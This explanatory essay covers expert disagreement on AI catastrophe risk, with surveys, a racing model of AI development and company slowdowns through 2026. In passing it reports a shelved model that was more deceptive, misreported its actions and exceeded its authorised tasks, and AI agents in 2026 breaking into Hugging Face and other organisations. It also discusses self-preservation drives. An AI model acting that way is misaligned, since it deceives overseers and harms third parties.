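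Both men have something to gain from being believed. LeCun's company is developing an alternative to language models, while LawZero received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments to develop safe AI. Neither these interests nor the two-to-one majority shows who is right, since three famous people are not a representative sample of experts. Their disagreement shows that people who know as much as anyone about how neural networks learn can still reach opposite conclusions. Judging the danger also requires views on how much better AI will become, whether companies will take enough care, and how far to trust arguments about systems that don't exist yet.

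### A survey of 111 experts

Some experts may be calm about AI risk because they don't know the research on AI safety. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by asking AI experts what they knew about safety and what they believed. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of those he invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers at a Cambridge fellowship programme he belonged to. Of the respondents, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

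Field asked how well respondents knew four ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. For example, a system built to prove theorems and one built to sell shoes could both do their jobs better with more computing power, and neither could do its job if it were switched off. The table shows how many experts knew each idea.

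| Idea | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem (making AI reliably pursue human values and interests) | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 8% |

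The survey's abstract mistakenly describes the 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence. People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About 43% of respondents were equally unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", a basic term in machine learning theory. 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, though far fewer could have named the theory behind this.

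Field found two broad outlooks. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to have a drive for self-preservation and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. The next table shows average agreement with some of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

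| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The evidence for the two outlooks is that experts' answers to these questions were correlated. They would also be correlated if experts were spread evenly between the two extremes, so the survey doesn't show that the field has split into two camps. At least 20% of respondents held a view from each outlook, since 43% of all respondents thought that people overstated the risks and 77% thought that researchers should be concerned about them.

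### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Experts who knew more about AI safety were less likely to dismiss AI risk. Among those who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% agreed that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Experts more familiar with instrumental convergence were also less likely to believe that people overstate catastrophic risks (r = −0.23). Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

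A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. With 111 people, the true correlation could easily be between −0.05 and −0.40.

Field's recruitment may have produced part of the link. The safety researchers came mostly from a programme that attracts worried people and teaches them these terms. Their published averages are all exact sevenths, so there were probably only seven of them, and none can have agreed with the statement about turning AI off. If all seven knew scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%. That is still well below 41%, but it would be based on fewer than twenty people.

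The link could also run the other way, because someone who already fears AI has a reason to read about the danger and learn the vocabulary. Sceptics may read one article, find it weak and stop before learning more terms. Some of Field's respondents gave reasons for rejecting what they read. One complained that a text extrapolated naively from a graph, and another that it offered drama instead of evidence. Similarly, people who know astrology's technical terms are probably more likely than others to believe in it, but not knowing those terms isn't why astronomers reject it.

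To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to randomly assign people to learn the arguments. They could recruit 800 doctoral students in machine learning who know little about AI safety, without mentioning risk in the invitation, and pay them enough that nearly all accept. Half would take a ten-week course on the safety literature and its best critics, and the other half would take an equally long course on something else. If knowledge causes concern, the students who took the safety course should be more worried than the others, both when the courses end and a year later. If knowledge and concern go together only because worried people seek out the literature, the two groups should give similar answers. Researchers could also record who stops reading, and when, to see whether sceptics give up early.

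Such an experiment would show whether the arguments persuade people, but not whether the arguments are right. A skilful teacher could probably use the same reading list to make students more or less worried.

Field ran a much smaller version within his survey. Each participant rated nine statements, read one short passage chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages warned about advanced technology. They were by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used as a comparison, was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Readers became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. They found Russell's passage the most convincing.

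Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment would probably have detected only a large effect. Five minutes of reading is also a poor test of what a person might learn in a year.

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project hardly changed their minds after weeks of debate, though other sceptics might be easier to persuade. Ignorance of the arguments can't explain their views, or Bengio's views before 2023. Some researchers might well worry more if they read more about AI risk, but Field's data don't show how many.

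### Experts and the public

On most questions, AI experts are less worried than the public, which is the opposite of what we would expect if knowledge of AI in general made people worry. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), McClain, Kennedy and colleagues at the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts between August and October 2024. They drew the experts from authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences. Some of these conferences were about business, policy or ethics, so not every expert had technical expertise.

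| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
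| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |

The experts worried about false information and bias as much as the public did, and most of them feared that the government would regulate AI too little. The two groups differed most on AI's overall effect, its effect on jobs and whether it would benefit them personally. Both may be right about their own prospects, since a machine-learning engineer can expect to earn more as AI spreads, while a cashier may lose a job.

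Some of the gap comes from who becomes an AI expert. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect on the country. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, it would have been about 50%, which still leaves a gap of more than 30 points.

Where experts work also seems to matter, as it did in the earlier research on nuclear waste. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies.

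*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) examined more closely how experts and the public weigh risks. It surveyed 119 academic AI experts and about 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated 15 scenarios, chosen at random from 71, of things AI might do within ten years. Most of the experts worked in Germany, and 62 of them described themselves as well informed or as having basic knowledge, not as experts.

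On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts gave an average of 19 for risk and 15 for benefit, while the public gave 35 for risk and −5 for benefit. The experts also gave risk less weight in their overall judgement of AI. If two people saw the same benefit in AI but their risk ratings differed by 50 points, their overall ratings would differ by about 10 points if they were experts and 18 points if they were members of the public. Benefit counted about three times as much as risk among experts and twice as much among the public. The ratio was higher among experts because risk had much less influence on their judgement than on the public's, while benefit had only slightly less.

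The averages conceal large differences between scenarios, as some of the results show.

| Within ten years, AI… | How likely: experts | How likely: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drives cars by itself | 60 | 69 | −11 | 36 |
| decides on medical treatments | 47 | 30 | 13 | 46 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |
| favours certain groups of people | 67 | 13 | 62 | 38 |
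| escapes human control | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |

The experts were much calmer than the public about AI driving cars or choosing treatments, and more worried about favouritism. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so a difference of ten points could easily be chance. The experts also thought it much less likely than the public did that AI would destroy humanity within ten years, and that difference is too large to be chance.

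The risk ratings probably mix how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. The experts gave a higher risk rating to AI writing scientific articles by itself (42) than to AI destroying humanity (31). They can't have meant that the articles would be worse, so people probably gave a low rating when they thought something wouldn't happen.

### Calm about daily life, uneasy about catastrophe

These results are compatible with the large surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or something as bad was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. A researcher might give an 80% chance that AI will make life better, a 10% chance that it will make life somewhat worse and a 10% chance that it will end in catastrophe. She could truthfully say that she expects a positive effect and is more excited than concerned, and still think that the danger of extinction deserves urgent attention.

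The answer options in Pew's question about major harm can hide such a view. Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* reports that 20% of experts and 35% of the public thought AI would cause major harm to humans, while 46% of experts and 18% of the public thought this unlikely. Our researcher would be among the 46%, because a 10% chance is unlikely.

The surveys also covered different periods. Brauner and colleagues asked about the next ten years and Pew about the next twenty, while the main question in the researcher surveys had no time limit. An expert who expects the danger to come in the 2050s would have little reason to mention it to Brauner or Pew.

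Nobody asked the same experts all these questions, so it isn't certain that many experts hold both views. The surveys also sampled different groups, since Pew included speakers at conferences on policy and business. But an expert can hold both views without contradiction, and readers can learn little about what experts think of extinction from a headline saying that experts are calmer than the public.

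### Intelligence, AI knowledge and concern

Among the general public, knowing more about AI doesn't have a consistent effect on attitudes towards it. Brauner and colleagues cite two studies, without giving the size of either effect. In the study by Lee and colleagues, people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw greater risks in AI. In the one by Novozhilova and colleagues, people who were more competent with technology and more familiar with AI trusted it more. Both findings could be true, since a person may trust a chatbot to summarise a letter and still worry about AI's effect on elections.

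In Brauner and colleagues' data, whether someone was an expert accounted for only about 2% of the variation in perceived risk. Knowledge also explained little of the difference between people in Field's survey. The academic experts in Brauner's study saw less risk than the public, while the experts in Field's survey who knew the safety literature saw more danger than other experts did. This could be because technical expertise and safety expertise have different effects, but self-selection could produce the same pattern.

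Other research measures abilities or attitudes that are only loosely related to judging catastrophic risk. *Artificial Intelligence Competence of K-12 Students Shapes Their AI Risk Perception* (2025) compares school students' self-rated skill with AI tools to their concerns about using AI for schoolwork, such as cheating. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) includes a short test of cognitive reflection, the ability to resist a tempting wrong answer, but it examines whether people believe an AI's predictions about their own behaviour, not whether they fear AI.

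Field, Pew, and Brauner and colleagues did not test their experts' intelligence or numeracy, so their data can't show whether the cleverest researchers worry more. A study would need about 780 AI researchers to detect a correlation of 0.1 reliably, and nearly all AI researchers are highly able, which makes any link between ability and worry harder to see.

Superforecasters tend to do well on tests of reasoning, so their low 2022 estimates of extinction risk are weak evidence that people who reason better worry less about AI. But they also differed from the AI specialists in knowledge and experience, so we can't tell how much of the difference in estimates came from intelligence.

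## 2015 to 2026: from seeing a danger to acting on it

Some people who have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe also founded the companies that build the most capable systems. In June 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, said in an interview that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, also reports that Altman would spend perhaps $100 billion on safety research if he were president. Six months later, Altman and Elon Musk announced OpenAI.

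The founders' careers and their companies' recent decisions provide some evidence that surveys can't about what worried people do when they have the chance to build the technology they fear.

### Why the founders built it anyway

Altman emailed Musk in May 2015 that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was coming anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. The email came out in Musk's later lawsuit and appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

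Musk was afraid of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, two other OpenAI founders recalled his concern that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, "could create an AGI dictatorship". Musk later tried to make OpenAI part of his car company, Tesla. According to Fortune (2024), he thought Tesla's chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small, but told his co-founders it wasn't zero. By late 2023 he had another AI company, xAI, with a chatbot called Grok.

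Dario Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons for building AI at all. He expects it to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he fears that authoritarian states will control it if democracies hold back. He also hopes for a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals copy its safety practices. To encourage this, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic.

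A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) put Anthropic's reasoning into numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly and a 60% chance when anyone else does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping on its own.

This depends on how Anthropic's presence affects the race. If Anthropic would win half the time, the chance of a good outcome is 70% with it in the race and 60% without it. But another strong competitor may make everyone hurry. If that lowered the chance of a good outcome by more than ten points whoever won, humanity would be safer without Anthropic. This is a serious possibility, since distrust of other people's laboratories helped to create OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

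### What the critics say

OpenAI's founders originally wanted to spread AI's benefits as widely as possible so that nobody could monopolise it. Some critics thought this plan was dangerous even if the founders meant well. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) compared it to sending every household instructions for a simple nuclear bomb, when a small mistake would usually cause an explosion that destroys half the world.

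Others think the warnings serve the companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that would favour it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere. The commentator Liron Shapira agreed that they were sincere but called the company's mission hypocritical, because people who see a safety-minded company building AI may conclude that it's fine for anyone to build it.

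In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) praises Amodei for admitting that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests can't be aligned, and points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

Altman expressed his fears before he had an AI company to advertise, so he is unlikely to have invented them for marketing. His conduct is harder to interpret. According to Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he proposed in June 2015 to delay a letter supporting AI regulation until the new laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed. Altman expected more people to support the letter once it was out, but the delay also gave the laboratory time to get started. Research on motivated reasoning suggests that even a sincere person can be too easily convinced by an argument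 for doing what they already wanted to do.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) showed in *Racing to the Precipice* how teams that fully understand a danger could still choose to take the risk. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

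A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works safely, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.1, both know this, and enmity is 1. If A takes every precaution, its score is 0.5, and B can win by cutting its own safety to just below 0.6. A would then get nothing, so it cuts its safety too. They keep cutting safety in turn until A's is down to 0.4. This gives A a score of 1.1, which B can't beat even with no precautions. A wins, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

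At an enmity of 0.5, B would be fairly content for A to win. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, B's expected payoff from losing is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. To win, B would have to cut its own safety below 0.4, which would also put its expected payoff below 0.4. B therefore doesn't try, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. In general, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

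Musk's fear of a dictatorship run by Hassabis corresponds to high enmity. In this model, fearing what a rival would do with AI makes a disaster more likely, even if the rival would have used it well.

The risk of disaster also depends on whether the rival understands the danger. Suppose enmity is still 0.5, but B wrongly believes that its AI will be safe without any precautions. B then has no reason to take any, and A has to cut its safety from 0.8 to 0.4 to stay ahead. The chance of disaster rises back to 60%, even though A understands the danger as well as before.

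### Why information can raise the danger

The teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and an upper limit, µ. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so skill decides most races if µ is large, and cutting corners matters more if it is small. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these average chances of disaster:

| Upper limit on capability (µ) | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
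|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In the middle row, a team that knows nothing about capabilities has an even chance of winning. If it cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises by about five percentage points. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, which cancels out the benefit.

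A team that discovers its capability is only 0.5 will probably lose, so it gives up little by taking risks, and its best choice is a safety level of 0.25. Strong teams remain careful as long as they don't know how strong their rivals are. Two teams with capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8 would then choose safety levels of 0.95 and 0.90. If they learn how close they are, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.1 to be sure of staying ahead.

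When cutting corners matters a lot and enmity is low, teams may behave more safely if they know one another's capabilities than if each knows only its own. But it is always at least as safe for teams to know nobody's capabilities, including their own.

The danger falls as µ rises because the typical gap between two teams grows. At a µ of 4, the average gap is 1.33, more than a team could gain by dropping every precaution. Making all teams more skilled by the same amount wouldn't have this effect. If A and B both gained half a point of capability, A's lead and safety level would both still be 0.4. The original paper therefore recommends research into kinds of AI where cutting corners brings little advantage, and it also recommends building trust and merging teams. With a µ of 2 and no information, going from two equally hostile teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 0% to 60%.

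### How far the model fits real laboratories

The model leaves out regulators, binding agreements and any chance to change course later. It also assumes that everyone agrees how much each precaution helps. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that even responsible developers will probably disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may decide what happens. If ten laboratories each had an independent 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 65%.

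In the same paper, Armstrong and colleagues expect racing to make laboratories more secretive. In their model, secrecy about capabilities can make a race safer, but they concede that it also makes trust harder to build. Outsiders could in principle check a laboratory's precautions without revealing to its rivals how close it is to winning.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a competitor's interest whatever the others do. If one country's decision to race makes another more likely to race, the first country can't treat its rival's speed as fixed. It would also suffer from any disaster its haste causes, and it may have overestimated the benefits of winning.

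In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Their choices depended on their opponent's last move and on who was ahead, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Differences in appetite for risk could not fully explain this. The stakes in a game are tiny compared with those facing an AI company, and it is hard to say whether higher stakes would make people more careful or more desperate to win.

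### Delays in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have sometimes slowed down. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to be released, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were preparing their own releases, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the staff to take the time they needed, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which is based on Bloomberg's reporting. After almost a week of tests, the staff concluded the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

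In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In tests, Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, didn't always report accurately what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that there is always a trade-off in safety and that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* describes the decision as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

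On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable.

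The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, estimated how much these measures would slow AI down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the pretraining pause would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because Anthropic's other research continued. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If the 14-day wait stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress he expects, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

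These estimates come from an uncertain model and measure only the effect on capability. If Anthropic used the six weeks to prevent the theft of its most powerful system, the benefit could be large even though AI progress hardly slowed. Outsiders can't easily check this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. The post adds that Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in October, in the document it filed before selling shares. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so even this critic believes Anthropic delayed something.

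A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, even if the company lost six weeks in a year, it would make as much progress in the other 46 as it used to make in 92.

### Why these cases can't isolate leaders' understanding

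Understanding the danger does not seem enough to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, because their leaders had been worried for years. Altman had talked about the end of the world 11 years before OpenAI shelved Astra, and Amodei had also long been concerned about safety. Amodei says slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this account, the practical implications of the danger changed even though his understanding of it stayed much the same.

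Public pressure changed too. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several incidents from 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta and Google reported similar break-ins by their own models in August and September. Any company that released a model with known problems that autumn would have risked a scandal, whatever its leaders believed about extinction.

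The companies also had commercial and legal reasons. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work, so OpenAI might have shelved Astra even if Altman had never thought about catastrophe. Companies can be liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and both firms could expect new laws. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but an important stock index was adding the company that day and many funds had to buy its shares, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay.

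To isolate the effect of understanding, researchers would need companies that faced the same markets, laws and scandals but whose leaders differed in how well they understood AI risk. Only a handful of leading AI companies exist, and all of them went through the same events that summer. Researchers also mostly learn about delays that companies choose to reveal, so they would miss companies that quietly ignored their safety staff or quietly listened to them.

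The decision about Claude 3.7 Sonnet is slightly better evidence, because Amodei made it before the incidents of 2026 and under pressure from competitors. But Anthropic already had a written policy on models that could help people make biological weapons, so the staff's warning didn't depend on his insight alone. The delay also lasted less than a week, and nobody knows what he would have done if testing had required a six-month delay.

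### What changes officials' minds

Governments could make every company slow down at once, which would remove much of the pressure in the racing model. It therefore matters whether technical training, scientific advisers or briefings improve officials' judgement of AI risk, but there is little evidence on this, and most of it is anecdotal.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario about the development of superintelligence. This shows that a detailed warning can reach a very senior official, but not that it changed his judgement. The Trump administration didn't become cautious. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump rejected the idea and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times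 called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

Officials who know the technology industry well can also be unworried. Sacks had been a technology executive and investor before he joined the government, and he dismissed Anthropic's warnings as a commercial tactic. One adviser's example can't show how expertise affects officials' judgement in general, especially since presidents choose advisers partly for their opinions.

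Events may matter more to politicians than explanations do. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun suggests that AI safety became a major political issue in 2026 because the Hugging Face break-in coincided with public anger about data centres. If she is right, politicians responded to a visible incident and to their voters after years of warnings about extinction had achieved little. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, instead blames the slowness of political institutions, which could make even a well-briefed legislature act too late. He compares these institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

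A parliament could test the value of briefings fairly cheaply by offering all members a course on AI and deciding by lot who takes it this year and who waits until next year. Researchers could then compare the two groups' forecasts of AI progress, their concern about catastrophe and their votes, though only the forecasts could later be checked for accuracy.

### When worried people can slow down

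People who recognise a danger also need the authority to act on it. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of leading US AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support work on ways to slow automated AI research. Few of the signatories could delay a model themselves. One observer in *Being Against Handoverism* describes AI builders who want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

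Formal authority may not be enough either. OpenAI's non-profit board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, if, for example, it thought the company was commercialising dangerous AI too quickly (Fortune, 2023). The board dismissed him in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Safety was not the board's stated reason, but the episode shows how hard it would have been to use this power against the wishes of employees and investors.

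Rivals' behaviour can encourage caution as well as haste. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators roughly the same access to Anthropic as its employees have, and Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. But *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei says that the later steps of his plan, which would limit the pace of progress, require coordination between companies and then between governments.

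Coordination matters because how much a company loses by delaying depends on who else delays. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead over OpenAI, stopping alone for six weeks could use up almost half of it. If all the US companies stopped for six weeks, none would lose ground to another, and only their lead over China would shrink. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that lead at six to seven months, so they would lose at most about a fifth of it.

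If American companies slowed down together, they might lose less of their lead over China than the usual argument implies, because Chinese companies make faster progress by learning from American models. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't do this. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. The time gained would still be limited, and Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and therefore probably require an agreement with China.

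Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January. Extending it while a rival was releasing a stronger model would be better evidence that concern can outweigh competition than the first six weeks have been.

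## 2023 to 2026: raising human ability while AI advances

A delay gives people more time to make AI safe, but some researchers doubt that people could do this at their current level of ability, even with decades to work on it. They want to make people more intelligent first. In 2013 and 2014, Muehlhauser and Bostrom disagreed about whether intelligence amplification would help safety work or capability work more. The debate has since resumed, and AI has become a much faster way to make researchers more capable.

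### People who know when they are wrong

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They explain their hopes for amplifying human intelligence in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the book's website. They believe that people could in principle make a superintelligence safe, but that today's researchers couldn't tell a real solution from one that only looks convincing. Alchemists had the same problem, since their theories felt like knowledge but never produced gold. In most sciences, researchers eventually discover such mistakes through experiments, but a failed experiment with superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

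Yudkowsky and Soares think that people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't. Such people would still make plenty of mistakes, but would no longer be systematically overconfident in unfamiliar subjects. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Einstein as a sign that this is possible, because he worked out general relativity from very little evidence, long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground.

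Einstein's success shows that a person can be right on little evidence, but not that such a person can tell when they are right. He later spent about thirty years looking for a unified theory of physics and never found one. The psychological research offers little support either, since intelligence had only a modest link with forecasting accuracy and hardly reduced myside bias. Nobody in these studies was cleverer than Einstein, so Yudkowsky and Soares could be right, but they are extrapolating far beyond the data. They themselves say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work.

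### Benson-Tilsen's case for amplification

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), gave a longer list of arguments in November 2025 in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. The shortest uses the reversal test, which Bostrom helped devise to check for status quo bias. Benson-Tilsen argues that making humanity less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were the safest, so he concludes that raising it would probably help.

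Muehlhauser might well have rejected the first step. A less intelligent world would probably develop AI more slowly, and he leaned towards thinking slower growth was safer. In a sequel, Benson-Tilsen himself raises a reason why the present level might be special. Laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so they could be unable to cope with a rapid change.

His next argument resembles Bostrom's point about foresight. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but helping the patient takes a great deal of knowledge. Similarly, people who just want to build powerful AI can try again after each failure, because a system that doesn't work harms nobody. People who want a superintelligence to be safe may get only one attempt, so they depend more on theory. This argument is strongest if nobody could recover from the first serious failure. Everyone survived the break-ins by AI agents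 in 2026, and developers could learn from them, though the lessons may not apply to systems that can overpower people.

Benson-Tilsen also thinks that smarter capability researchers would be more likely to notice the danger in their own work. Someone who has played with exponential growth since childhood may be frightened by the first thousand cases of a new disease, while other people see only a small number. He accepts that very intelligent people can deceive themselves, but he thinks this gets harder as they understand a danger better, because understanding makes it more concrete. For example, most people would recoil from a needle that had just been in someone with HIV because they know how the virus spreads, even though they can't see it. He adds that if a large group of clearly more capable people called AI lethal, capability researchers could no longer tell themselves that their critics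 didn't understand the technology.

This could happen, but Hinton, Bengio and LeCun understand neural networks about as well as anyone and still disagree about the danger. Altman and Amodei saw a danger and built the systems anyway. Benson-Tilsen responds to the second problem by arguing that amplification would also weaken the motive to build AI, since millions of geniuses could cure diseases and invent things without it. That might persuade people who want AI for its benefits to humanity, but is less likely to persuade those who want to make money or get ahead of a rival.

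### His case against it

The sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects reasons why amplification might make things worse, though Benson-Tilsen doesn't believe all of them. He considers gains of 30 to 50 IQ points and assumes that anyone could have the treatment, because he thinks restricting it to good people would be impractical and ethically fraught. Yudkowsky and Soares instead imagine a carefully chosen team that starts out visibly altruistic. Benson-Tilsen's assumption is the harder test of amplification, since the treatment would also benefit people who want to build AI quickly.

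Capability work may make better use of extra talent than safety work does. Capability researchers can run many experiments in parallel and see what works, and they can often combine a new training method with many existing models. In safety work, the most important problems may appear only in systems that don't exist yet, and progress often means discovering why an approach can't succeed. Benson-Tilsen suggests that capability work therefore gains from many fairly clever people, while safety work gains mostly from a few extraordinary ones. Safety work may also need more patience and humility, which don't necessarily come with a high IQ.

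He also distinguishes large training runs from speculative research on entirely new kinds of AI. Speculative research depends more on difficult ideas, so amplification should speed it up more. It is also harder to regulate, because inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than a theorist with an ordinary computer.

Regulation may depend more on time than on new ideas. Campaigners have to explain the danger, the public has to accept it, and governments have to negotiate. Most of the people involved are already alive and would get little or no cognitive enhancement, so they would work at the usual pace while research sped up.

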